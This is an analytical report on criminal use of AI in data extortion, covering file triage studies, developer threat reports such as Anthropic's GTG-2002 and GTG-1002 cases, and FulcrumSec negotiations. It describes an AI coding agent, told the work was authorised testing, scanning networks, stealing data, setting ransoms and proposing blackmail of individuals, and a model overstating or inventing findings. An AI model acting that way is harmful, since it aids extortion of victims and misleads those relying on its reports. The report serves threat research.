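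Carlini and colleagues used a model to search a million random images from the web for financially sensitive content. It flagged 210 images, but only 12 were sensitive. Most of the others were harmless, like stock photos of credit cards. Because sensitive images were so rare, the model's precision was below 6% even though it wrongly flagged only about one image in 5,000. At roughly a cent per image searched, each of the 12 cost more than $800 to find.

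A precision of 12% can still save an extortionist a lot of work. To find one relevant file, he would have to read about 100 files picked at random, but only about nine of the flagged files. If he wants ten damaging documents to show the victim, he can expect to read fewer than 90 flagged files. If he wants to sell the whole collection instead, checking all 39,200 flagged files at a minute each would take about 650 hours, and he would still miss 35% of the relevant ones.

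He could also have a model check the flagged files again. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, precision would rise to 63% and recall would fall to 42%. In practice, the gain in precision would probably be smaller, because a model that misjudges a file once is likely to misjudge it again.

### False alarms in newer tests

The 5% false-positive rate in the example is an assumption, and some newer tests found much higher rates. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) had models sort 1,000 artificial documents into six kinds of sensitive or malicious material and one harmless kind. Four commercial models from 2025 recognised at least 99% of the documents containing passwords and other credentials, but wrongly flagged 22% to 63% of the harmless documents. At a rate of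 22%, precision in the 700,000-file example would be about 3%.

Dobrovolskyi trained a smaller open model for this task, and it wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless documents. It runs on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, so companies can use it without sending their files to anyone. A thief could also use such a model to sort stolen files without an AI company noticing.

These results need some caution because Dobrovolskyi was testing his own tool and didn't tailor the instructions to each commercial model. He also included borderline documents meant to confuse the models, so false alarms would probably be less common among ordinary files. On 500 documents from public collections, his model's lead over the best commercial one shrank from 15 percentage points to about 7.

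Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025), in *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, searched real files for sensitive information. Scientists who post papers on the preprint archive arXiv usually upload the source files too, and these often contain comments that do not appear in the finished paper. They examined 100,000 submissions, more than 1.2 terabytes of data. Using pattern matching and LLMs, they found thousands of pieces of personal information, hundreds of exposed credentials, and remarks about internal disputes and confidential peer reviews. For ethical reasons they did not try the credentials, so they do not know how many still worked.

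Before using an LLM, the researchers filtered out comments that were empty, repetitive or purely technical, which cut the text by 89%. They estimated that this lowered the cost of feeding it to a small commercial model from over $3,000 to about $344. The same approach would work for stolen files, so a thief could afford to search a large haul, but he would miss any secrets that the filter removed.

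### Document review in lawsuits

Document review may be the closest legal work to data triage. Parties to American lawsuits have to hand over relevant documents, and their lawyers may need to search all of a company's files to find them. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to do this, using 45,004 documents from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant if it showed that the company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An extortionist looking for evidence of wrongdoing would make similar judgements.

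*Gen AI TAR*, by the legal-technology analyst Cameron, compares a commercial LLM tool with human reviewers using older machine-learning software. An expert checked a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant. By his judgments, the LLM tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents (recall), and 28.6% of the documents it flagged were relevant (precision). The human reviewers had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. The LLM review took one lawyer 18 hours, while the other review took 24 people 1,123 hours.

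Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the two recall figures are not comparable. Redgrave counted everything the LLM flagged, but counted the older software's finds only if junior lawyers had also approved them. If the junior lawyers' approval is required for both, recall is 59.5% for the LLM and 64% for the older software. If it is required for neither, recall is 88% for the LLM and 97% for the older software, though the older software then needs so much human labelling that few lawyers would think it worthwhile.

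Cormack and Grossman also tested their own method, which learns from 2,000 documents labelled by people. It roughly matched the LLM and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer. They have an interest in its success, but the result suggests that an LLM would help an extortionist more by avoiding the labelling than by being more accurate. At the pace of Redgrave's reviewers, labelling 2,000 documents would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, and a gang would have to repeat the work for each new victim. An LLM needs only written instructions, which a gang could reuse.

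Redgrave's figures imply that the LLM wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents. If only 1% of files were relevant and the error rates stayed the same, about 5% of the files it flagged would be relevant. An earlier test on 569,034 emails used older methods in which people guide the software. Only 0.3% to 1.5% of the emails were relevant to each request, yet 67% to 88% of those flagged were relevant. This implies that the methods wrongly flagged less than 1% of the irrelevant emails. Sorting can therefore work even when relevant files are rare, but Redgrave's LLM was much less selective than the older methods.

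Some apparent errors were disagreements between people. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. When Redgrave showed the expert the LLM's reasoning on 151 close calls, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron points out that nobody knows whether these changes were corrections or whether the expert had merely been persuaded. An extortionist would have an even less certain standard for judging documents, because a document is valuable to him only if the victim fears its release.

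Cameron also notes that Redgrave tested only yes-or-no decisions, not summaries or accounts of events. An extortionist needs to know why a document is damaging and how it relates to other documents, and high recall does not guarantee that a model can explain this correctly.

### From finding accounts to pricing a ransom

None of these experiments tested ransom pricing. Carlini and colleagues calculated what it cost to find secrets, but not what anyone would pay to keep them quiet. Dobrovolskyi's test came closest to examining a victim's finances, but it only asked models to recognise financial documents. The commercial models categorised 61 to 63% of them correctly. Recognising such documents is only the first step in the harder task of using them to estimate how much cash a company could raise.

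Setting a ransom also requires a more complete search than writing a threat. Suppose a good estimate needs three documents: the latest accounts, a bank statement and the insurance policy. If a model has a 65% chance of finding each, and the chances are independent, it will find at least one of them 96% of the time but all three only 27% of the time. One document may be enough to frighten the victim, but a ransom based on the accounts alone could be badly wrong if the company has little cash or a large insurance policy.

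Even with all three documents, the model could misread them, for example by mistaking an old policy for a current one or a subsidiary's balance for the whole group's. As in the earlier example of rich and poor victims, enough such mistakes could eliminate the benefit of having an estimate.

### Persuading donors and threatening victims

The evidence on how persuasively AI writes is better, though it comes from friendlier conversations than extortion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. In three of the experiments, people discussed a political issue by text with either an AI model or a human. The AI models changed opinions more than champion debaters did, even when the debaters had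 prepared for hours and could earn bonuses.

The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI model raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI model, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

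The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. In the political experiments, debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while AI models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell them apart.

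An extortionist could use the same advantage by having a model sort the stolen files and fill each reply with facts about the victim. False claims would be riskier for him than they were in the experiments, because a victim can often check them against its own records. A company that catches him inventing a document has reason to doubt everything else he says he took.

Donors and victims also decide for different reasons. Donors who believe in a charity give willingly, and those in this experiment gave from a bonus they had just received. An extortion victim may face a demand for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many victims would rather pay the criminal nothing. Executives, lawyers and an insurer may take several days to decide, while the typical donation chat lasted ten minutes.

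Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were volunteers and that they did not test experienced negotiators, who might do better than debaters or canvassers. They also prevented everyone from copying and pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders. A gang's negotiators can paste in prepared text, so an AI model would probably have less of a speed advantage over them.

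The effects mostly faded with time. In the political experiments, the AI models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people resurveyed five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation chats, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. This fading would matter less to an extortionist than to a charity that wants regular donors, because the victim needs to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through.

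## What AI developers recorded of criminal use in 2025

In 2025 a criminal used an AI model on real victims' data to do much of what researchers had tried on old emails and planted files. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, gives the fullest account, because the criminal used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic calls the criminal GTG-2002. GTG-2002 threatened to publish stolen files but did not encrypt the victims' systems. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

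### One operator and one agent

Claude Code took part in the break-ins from the start. In a file of standing instructions for the agent, the operator claimed that the work was authorised security testing and set out preferred methods and priorities. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones and collected passwords inside the networks it entered. It also helped the operator reach more important machines and disguised malicious programs as ordinary Microsoft software.

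Black Basta had a separate data analyst who studied files that other members had stolen. In this case, the AI agent that explored a network could also read what it found there, and according to Anthropic it helped decide which data to copy. An intruder who chooses files before copying them needs less time than one who copies everything and sorts it later, and may set off fewer alarms. Anthropic does not report how much data this operator took.

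### From stolen records to a demand

Claude Code extracted and analysed data from several victims, including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. The data included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and technical documents covered by American arms-export rules. Claude Code organised thousands of records about individuals so that the operator could make money from the records.

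It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Under Conti's usual rule of 1% of annual revenue, those sums would correspond to organisations with revenue of $7.5 million to $50 million. That rule is hard to apply to a government office or a religious institution, which may have no sales and may not appear in a commercial database. Their internal budgets would be a better guide, and an agent that had already copied those budgets could read them with little extra work.

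Anthropic does not explain how the model used a victim's financial records to set a ransom. An illustration in its report lists the kinds of information involved, such as budgets, cash holdings, investments and salaries. These are a better guide than revenue to what a victim can afford, but they don't show whether the victim has backups or how much it fears publication of the stolen data.

For each victim, Claude Code also wrote what Anthropic calls a "profit plan", which listed several ways to make money from the same data. The operator could blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or extort the people whose details were in it. Anthropic's illustration of a plan also includes a combined approach, in which the operator blackmails the organisation first and sells the data if that fails, along with estimates of revenue and the chance of success.

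Having a buyer for stolen data reduces how much a thief gains from knowing what each victim would pay. In the earlier example, half the victims would pay up to $100,000 and half up to $500,000, and knowing each victim's limit was worth $50,000 per victim. Suppose the thief can sell the data of anyone who refuses for $50,000. If he asks everyone for $500,000, he now averages $275,000 per victim instead of $250,000. If he knows each victim's limit, he still averages $300,000, because every victim pays and he sells nothing. The knowledge is now worth only $25,000 per victim. Anthropic does not report that this operator sold any data.

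Of these options, extorting individuals would have taken people the most work. A stolen donor list might contain thousands of names, and someone would have to decide which donors had something to hide and write to each of them. Carlini and colleagues had predicted that models would make such tailored blackmail affordable. Anthropic reports that the agent proposed extorting individuals, but not that the operator tried it.

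The ransom notes contained exact financial figures, the number of employees and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. They appeared on victims' computers during startup. Each gave its own contact address, a deadline of 48 to 72 hours and penalties that grew over time.

In the double-extortion model, internal company figures like these could help prove that the theft was real, and mentioning a regulator may lead the victim to expect more harm from publication. By contrast, Conti's note to one victim in 2022 contained nothing that the group would have had to open a file to learn.

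The deadlines were also much shorter than the nine days that Black Basta gave the Brazilian company on its leak site. A short deadline leaves the victim less time to find out what it has lost, but also less time to raise money or get its insurer's approval. Anthropic does not report any replies from victims, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operator enforced the deadlines or was willing to negotiate them.

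### How much of this Anthropic showed

Almost everything public about GTG-2002 comes from Anthropic. The Japan Times, for example, attributed its account to the company. Anthropic has little reason to invent an embarrassing misuse of its own product, and it had records that nobody else could see, but it published only a description of them.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a shorter post by Anthropic, explains that the company's own threat-intelligence team created the report's profit plan and ransom note for demonstration. One caption in the report calls the note simulated but also describes it as generated by Claude after analysing extracted files. The two documents show what kinds of content the team saw, but they can't show whether the real notes had the right figures or cited regulations that applied to the victim.

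The figures are also imprecise. The highest demand in the ransom notes was $500,000 according to the detailed account, but according to the report's summary, demands occasionally exceeded that amount. The operation potentially affected 17 organisations, but Anthropic does not say how many received a demand.

Anthropic's account reports no ransom payments, so its claim that the model calculated "optimal ransom amounts" is untested. Testing it would require knowing how much victims paid and comparing that with what a simpler rule would have earned from similar victims. The wide range of demands does not show that they were optimal, because charging every victim 1% of revenue would also produce a wide range.

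Anthropic has also described the operator's role differently at different times. In August 2025 the head of its threat-intelligence team, Jacob Klein, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier case. These statements can both be true if the agent did the hands-on work at every stage while a person told it what to do next, but they leave unclear who made the final decision on each ransom.

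The evidence that AI saves labour is stronger than the evidence that it increases income. One person attacking 17 organisations in 30 days would have less than two days for each, including the break-in. Black Basta's attackers spent two days on the Brazilian company's network alone, and they had colleagues to handle the extortion. Even if only some of the 17 organisations received a full analysis and a demand, one person would have had a lot of work to do.

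### What a developer's logs can show

When a criminal uses an AI agent such as Claude Code, the agent's developer may be able to see the criminal's instructions, the data the agent reads, the commands it runs and the text it writes. This is unusually good evidence of what criminals do after a break-in, because an investigator at the victim's office can find the ransom note but usually not the analysis behind it.

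The developer normally can't see whether victims reply or pay, because they reply by email or through a chat site and pay into a cryptocurrency wallet. Bitcoin payments are public, so anyone with the address from a ransom note can look for payments to it, as Castaño and colleagues did with LockBit's addresses. Anthropic does not report doing this for GTG-2002.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that criminals may use different models at different points in an operation. One company might then have logs of someone writing malware, while another has logs of someone summarising a set of accounts. If the criminal runs an open model on his own computer, no developer has logs of that use.

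Triage is also harder to recognise as a crime than breaking in. A lawyer, an accountant or a thief might ask a model to find the insurance policy in a folder of company documents. In the GTG-2002 case, the same agent had also broken into the networks, which made the purpose of the later work much clearer. A thief who obtained the files another way and only asked a model to summarise them would look more like an ordinary user. Developers therefore probably miss more cases of triage than of malware writing, and the small number they have published is weak evidence that triage is rare.

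Developers also choose which cases to publish and tend to pick striking ones, so their reports can show that criminals have used AI in a particular way, but not how often. Incident responders and analysts, who have studied groups such as FulcrumSec and DragonForce from the outside, are not limited to what one developer can see.

### Profiles from stolen passwords

The August 2025 report also describes a criminal who used Claude to study people before choosing whom to attack. Password-stealing malware, like the kind that took the technical-support login in the Black Basta case, produces files called stealer logs for each infected computer. These contain saved passwords and often a list of websites the owner has visited. Criminals trade the logs in bulk, so a buyer has to find the few that lead to valuable targets.

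A member of a Russian-language hacking forum connected Claude to such logs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving a model access to outside files and tools. The system sorted the websites into categories such as social media and games, counted how often the owner visited each one, and ranked their interests. It combined the results into a profile of their behaviour.

Anthropic concludes that this allowed more sophisticated targeting in later attacks, but it names no such attack. The actor had shown the system to other forum members, which is some evidence that it worked, but also gave the actor a reason to make it look good. Much of what Anthropic describes doesn't need an LLM, since a program with a list of well-known websites could sort and count them. An LLM would be more useful for unfamiliar sites, or for identifying logins that belong to people who manage a company's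 network.

One sentence in the write-up, about the actor refining "evasion techniques", is also doubtful. It appears word for word in the report's account of a malware developer, where it makes more sense, so Anthropic may have copied it by mistake. The case still shows that criminals were interested in automated triage before a break-in, when it can help them decide which stolen login to use.

### How a spying operation sorted its data

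In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group wanted intelligence, not ransoms, but it also had to sort what it stole. At one technology company, it had Claude search databases, pick out proprietary information and categorise the results by intelligence value.

According to Anthropic's timeline of one such database theft, Claude spent two to six hours logging in with stolen credentials, mapping the database, extracting account details, sorting the results by sensitivity and usefulness, and writing a summary. The human operators spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing its findings and approving what to take. Working out how an unfamiliar database is organized was one of the slowest jobs for extortion groups without AI, so Claude's mapping of the database is probably the part of the case most relevant to them.

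The logs also showed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote. Anthropic treats this as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to read. The pattern shows that large amounts of data passed through the model, but it gives little indication of how well the model analysed them.

Claude made mistakes that matter for triage. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no error rate, so the case can't be compared with the precision and recall figures from laboratory tests.

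Such errors could hurt an extortionist more than a spy. A spy who receives a public document loses some time, but an extortionist who threatens to publish it has no leverage, because the victim would gain nothing by paying to keep it secret. Someone who spends 20 minutes on a summary of several hours' work may catch a bad password by trying it, but is less likely to notice that a supposedly secret contract is on a government website.

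Spies and extortionists also need a model to find different things in stolen data. A spy may want product designs for the information in them, even if the owner wouldn't mind losing them. An extortionist needs material the owner is afraid to have exposed, which might be an embarrassing email with no intelligence value. The spying case is therefore stronger evidence that a model can search stolen data than that it can choose material for a threat.

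### Records from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had published reports on more than 40 networks of abusive accounts by October 2025. The cyber cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) involve people who used ChatGPT to develop malware, steal credentials or write phishing messages. None involves anyone sorting a victim's documents, setting a ransom or writing a demand.

In the closest case, a Russian-speaking operator wanted code to extract passwords from browsers, read cryptocurrency wallet files and send the results to a Telegram account. OpenAI classes this as help with post-compromise activity. ChatGPT supplied pieces of code, which the operator probably assembled and ran elsewhere, but OpenAI says it could not verify what happened outside its platform. It would have seen the stolen data only if the operator had brought it back to ChatGPT, whereas Claude Code itself handled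 the data GTG-2002 stole. The two companies' records may therefore differ partly because the criminals were using different products.

OpenAI saw these actors adding AI to their existing methods, mostly to save time and avoid errors. It found no sign that its models had given them new abilities. A gang that kept its usual rule for setting ransoms and had a model look up the figures would fit this pattern.

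Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) lists the main cases from OpenAI's next report, published in February 2026. They are romance scams, fake legal services, influence campaigns and a state-linked harassment effort, and none is data extortion. One romance scam is still relevant to negotiation because it shows that criminals had begun to automate conversations with victims, although these victims believed they were talking to a friend. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes this scam as a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, combining an automated chatbot with messages that the scammers produced by prompting ChatGPT by hand.

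Google's reports describe attackers' use of AI in broader terms. In November 2025, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a shift from using AI for productivity to using malware that can change its behaviour with AI while it runs. In February 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Google has also written that government-backed attackers use its Gemini models to enable "post-compromise activities", but that phrase could mean anything from moving through a network to reading files.

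Google found from forensic data that attackers who had compromised AI software tried to move into the wider network and to carry out ransomware attacks and extortion. In these attacks the AI software was the point of entry, and Google does not describe a model writing the extortion demands.

According to the OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), Google reported in September 2026 that criminals use autonomous agents to automate parts of their attacks, including extortion. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, and it does not specify whether the agents sorted stolen data, set ransoms or wrote to victims.

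### Counting what banned users did

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched what each user had done with Claude to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations.

Exfiltration and "impact" each made up only 2.8% of the observations. Impact includes extortion as well as encrypting or destroying data. By contrast, 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop capabilities, mainly malware. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later stages.

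This is the best evidence from any developer against the idea that AI helps criminals most after the break-in, but it is biased because it counts techniques, and breaking in takes more of them than demanding money. The median account used 16 techniques. If 15 of those served to get in and avoid detection and one was extortion, extortion would make up about 6% of the total, even if it saved the criminal most of his labour or brought in all of his money.

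About 56% of the accounts had used Claude for a technique called "data from local system", which means searching a computer for files worth taking. That sounds like triage, but it could also describe asking Claude to write malware that copies every spreadsheet it finds. The published figures do not separate these uses, and they have no category for estimating what a victim can pay.

During the year, automated exfiltration rose by 6.2% and the search for accounts inside networks by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of capabilities by 12%. Better detection may explain part of the change. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, so it probably underrepresents criminals who used Claude just to read stolen files.

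### Extortion cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further extortion. Several of the people involved were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted stolen material on a public website to press the victim to pay.

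Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic says the operators often gave an agent a general goal and let it explore, write its own scripts and summarise the results. Many of the operators may not have understood the networks they were stealing from.

Some criminals used Claude to build tools that made stolen data easier to search. One French-speaking operator linked to ShinyHunters combined several stolen French data sets, including about 400,000 records from a telecommunications company, into a searchable service. A political activist, also French-speaking, built a search engine of tens of millions of rows that matched people across different leaks and put their phone numbers and identity numbers into a common format. The activist published the results to expose supporters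 of a political movement, not to get a ransom, but the same work would help a thief sell a whole collection in usable form.

The largest demand in these cases came from a Russian-speaking actor who stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either as a ransom or by selling the data. Anthropic does not report that Claude chose that figure, or that it wrote the demands in the ShinyHunters cases. Anthropic says people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money from them. GTG-2002 is the only case in these reports where Anthropic describes a model setting ransoms.

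Anthropic argues that many commentators focus too much on AI finding new ways to break in, because the danger is greater across the whole attack. That supports studying what criminals do after a break-in, but the whole attack also includes finding targets and building tools. Anthropic also expects autonomous AI to cut attackers' costs while leaving their potential payoffs "largely unchanged", which would make poorer victims worth attacking. If so, criminals gain mainly by handling more victims with fewer people, and AI has not made them much better at getting money out of each one. Anthropic offers no payment data for this, just as it had none in 2025 when it called the ransoms optimal.

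## What incident responders and analysts saw in extortion cases

Negotiators and threat analysts read the messages that extortionists send to victims, but unlike AI developers, they have to infer whether a model helped write them. Much of what they have reported about AI concerns FulcrumSec, a group that steals data without encrypting anything.

FulcrumSec has been active since about September 2025, but GuidePoint Security found that it only began listing victims regularly in late April 2026. It usually gets in with passwords and access keys that companies have left exposed, and it sometimes combines several stolen databases to build fuller records on the same people. GuidePoint believes the group relies heavily on LLMs to go through stolen data and summarise the sensitive parts for victims and for its leak site.

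Many of the facts about FulcrumSec come from the group itself. WatchGuard's *FulcrumSec*, a profile by a security company, describes the group's long write-ups of its own break-ins and its several websites for shaming victims. The victim count also relies mostly on the group's claims. SOCRadar's *Avnet Ransomware Attack*, an entry in a commercial tracker, counts 27 victims up to September 2026 and marks 26 of them as "claimed". It also dates the attack on the electronics distributor Avnet to 1 May 2026, although Avnet had discovered it seven months earlier.

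### Avnet's files and Avnet's OpenAI key

Avnet noticed on 26 September 2025 that someone had broken into cloud storage used by one of its sales tools. FulcrumSec claimed to have taken 1.3 terabytes of compressed data, or 7 to 12 terabytes once unpacked. BornCity's *Electronics distributor Avnet confirms data leak (Sept. 2025)* (2025) reports that Avnet confirmed the break-in but said nobody could easily read most of the data without its own sales software, which the attackers did not have.

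Someone signing as the group replied in a comment under the article that about 100 gigabytes were plain text and the rest was in a common table format that free software can open. The news site BleepingComputer had already found personal details in plain text in some samples, and BornCity's author looked at others and recognised customers in Europe. These samples support the criminals' claim that outsiders could read the data. Avnet maintained that the information was not sensitive as defined by European data-protection law.

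The argument was about how much damage publication would do, since Avnet had little to fear if the files were unreadable. A thief can answer that objection by showing what the files contain, and FulcrumSec gave the malware-research account vx-underground a finished dossier. According to *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026), the dossier included a complete file list, an explanation of the files, images of them and a note on the group's logo. vx-underground remarked that the group had done all the research and writing for it.

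FulcrumSec said it used Avnet's stolen OpenAI keys to generate a rough report on the incident and to write more scripts for exploring and copying data. Programs use these keys to access OpenAI's models, and OpenAI bills the account the keys belong to, so Avnet would have paid for the analysis of its stolen files. Avnet confirmed the break-in to the press, but not FulcrumSec's claim about the keys.

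If the claim is true, using the stolen key probably saved little money, since Carlini and colleagues spent little on searching the Enron emails. The key may have been more useful for avoiding suspicion. OpenAI would have seen the requests coming from Avnet's account, where summarising Avnet's files looks like ordinary office work.

### Explaining a database to its owner

GuidePoint's best evidence comes from a negotiation over a large and complicated customer database. The unnamed victim seems to have asked how FulcrumSec had matched people across databases with some scrambled values. GuidePoint published only a re-creation of FulcrumSec's answer.

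In the re-creation, the attackers explain that nearly every table shares one key, so they could use a single customer's identity number to find that person's bank account, driving licence, income, credit score and loan history. They add that the company had scrambled the identity numbers in a way that was easy to undo, but concede that it had protected passwords properly.

An attacker who had taken nothing could not have written this, and the company's own engineers could check every step. A real thief needs this kind of proof in the double-extortion game of Meurs and colleagues. It may also have changed the company's view of its potential losses, because dozens of tables full of codes look fairly harmless until somebody shows that they can be combined into complete identities.

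The group then used the analysis to justify its ransom demand. GuidePoint summarizes the group's position as "this is why we have set the ransom at this amount", and contrasts that approach with the usual practice of taking revenue figures from ZoomInfo or Crunchbase. Of the cases responders have described, this case is the closest to a ransom based on the stolen files. But GuidePoint does not report the amount or the outcome, and it does not claim that a model chose the amount.

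GuidePoint inferred that the group had used a model, though it never saw the group do so. It based this on analysis more complex than the group's known abilities would suggest, unusually precise language, and short negotiations.

Each of these grounds is open to doubt. The talks may have been short, but an extortionist has the data before he sends his first message. FulcrumSec claims to have spent about two and a half months inside another victim's systems, which is long enough for a person to study a database. The attackers told the company that its design made the matching trivial. They had a motive to belittle its security, but if one key really connected almost everything, an experienced database engineer might have found it quickly.

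FulcrumSec's English is the weakest evidence that the group used a model to write. GuidePoint compares it with the English of gangs who are not native speakers, but notes in the same report that FulcrumSec sometimes uses British spelling and may include English speakers, who would not need a model to write clearly.

A model probably did help, and the main evidence is the group's own statement that it used AI on other victims' data. The group might still have managed without one. AI saves an extortionist labour, and GuidePoint describes criminals' use of it as a way to do existing work with less effort.

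### The $25 million demand to Novo Nordisk

On 11 June 2026 the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, which sells Wegovy and Ozempic, said that intruders had accessed a limited number of its systems. Two days later the hacking group FulcrumSec contacted a news site that covers data theft. DataBreaches.Net's *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid* (2026) and Reuters' *Hacking group claims major hack of Novo Nordisk* report the group's account, only part of which Novo Nordisk confirmed.

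| Subject | FulcrumSec's claim | What Novo Nordisk confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | From March, for about two and a half months | Unauthorised access to a limited number of systems |
| Amount taken | 1.3 terabytes in 700,717 files | No figure |
| Trial participants | About 11,500, without names | A limited amount of data, without names |
| Drug research | Five undisclosed drug programmes and private AI models | Nothing |
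| Use of AI | A team of AI agents analysed the private models | Nothing |
| Ransom | $25 million demanded and refused | Nothing |

Reuters could not immediately verify the data that FulcrumSec posted. Thomas Willkan of the security firm Lab-1, who follows the group closely, told Reuters that its claims are usually legitimate. That makes it more likely that the group had the files, but does not show whether it understood them.

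According to Uren, FulcrumSec told DataBreaches.Net that the stolen research could save a competitor three to five years of development. Making that estimate takes more than finding a password or an insurance policy, because someone has to judge how far along a drug programme is and how hard it would be to repeat. If the group took the estimate from its AI agents, it relied on them for a judgement that few extortionists could check. Claude often overstated its findings in the Chinese spying operation that Anthropic described. An extortionist who believes an inflated valuation may hold out for a sum that nobody will pay.

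The years a competitor would save are also the wrong measure of what Novo Nordisk would pay, because a competitor would run a serious legal risk by using stolen research, and Novo Nordisk could not be sure that payment would stop a sale. The $25 million figure doesn't show how the group set its price either. Conti's rule of 1% of revenue would give that figure for a company with annual sales of $2.5 billion, and Novo Nordisk is many times larger. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that the company received a separate demand for $50 million at about the same time, over what was apparently a smaller set of data, so at least one of the two prices had little to do with the amount stolen.

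After the refusal, FulcrumSec put 264 gigabytes online and said it was exploring private sales of other material. The email-security company Paubox says a second release allegedly contained 30 AI models and 70 datasets. The group said it would withhold the details of employees, doctors and patients, and information about the machinery in Novo Nordisk's factories. It called this "harm reduction".

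Holding files back also requires sorting, because someone has to work out which ones could hurt patients or endanger a factory. Withholding those files may help a group get paid, since victims are paying for a promise, and a group that can point to files it chose not to publish looks a little more likely to keep its promise.

FulcrumSec also called Novo Nordisk's security catastrophic for a company of that size. Uren thinks this was part of the extortion, because evidence of carelessness would help anyone suing the company. In double-extortion terms, the group was trying to raise the cost of exposure without finding anything new in the files.

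Data stolen from a later victim needed far less interpretation. In September 2026 the extortion group posted records on 8.7 million people after Manchester Airports Group refused to pay, according to TechRadar's *Manchester Airports hackers just posted the data of 8.7 million people online*. The records included email addresses, phone numbers and car registrations, so customers would clearly object to their release. The extortion group's figures are again uncertain. TechRadar quotes a claim of half a terabyte, while CircleID's *FulcrumSec Claims 86 GB Data Theft in Manchester Airports Breach* gives 86 gigabytes and notes that the company did not confirm the extortion group's claims about the scale.

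### DragonForce's lawyers

DragonForce ranked third by claimed victims in the second quarter of 2026. It has claimed to employ lawyers, both during negotiations and in advertisements for new affiliates. GuidePoint considers this almost certainly false and believes the "lawyer" is an LLM. The claim is meant to persuade victims that the group knows what they must report and how a leak could expose them to lawsuits.

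GuidePoint publishes none of the supposed legal advice and does not explain how it ruled out a person with some legal knowledge. WereWolves had made a similar claim, and the ransomware group Qilin introduced an in-house legal service in 2025, according to ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers. Those claims may be false as well. A gang can claim to have a lawyer without having one or using a model, but a model can help it answer when the victim asks a question.

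Writing threats of this kind takes much less reading of the stolen data than FulcrumSec's explanation of the database did. American banks, for example, have 36 hours to notify their regulator after determining that a reportable incident has happened. Listed companies have four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it is material. A model could produce these rules given only the victim's industry.

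Accurate legal advice can also work against the extortionist. A bank that must report a breach to its regulator cannot hide it from the regulator by paying, though it might still pay to keep customers' files off the internet. Inaccurate advice stops being persuasive once the victim's own lawyers see it. The tactic should therefore work best on smaller companies that answer the criminals before calling a lawyer, and GuidePoint expects unprepared victims to suffer most as criminals negotiate more professionally.

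### A chatbot that negotiates

Global, a ransomware service that appeared in 2025, advertised a chatbot for dealing with victims. Notebookcheck's *AI-powered cyber extortion*, which relies on the news outlet Axios, reports that the system also analyses encrypted sample files. This feature would be useful for the routine messages about decryption that made up much of the LockBit chats.

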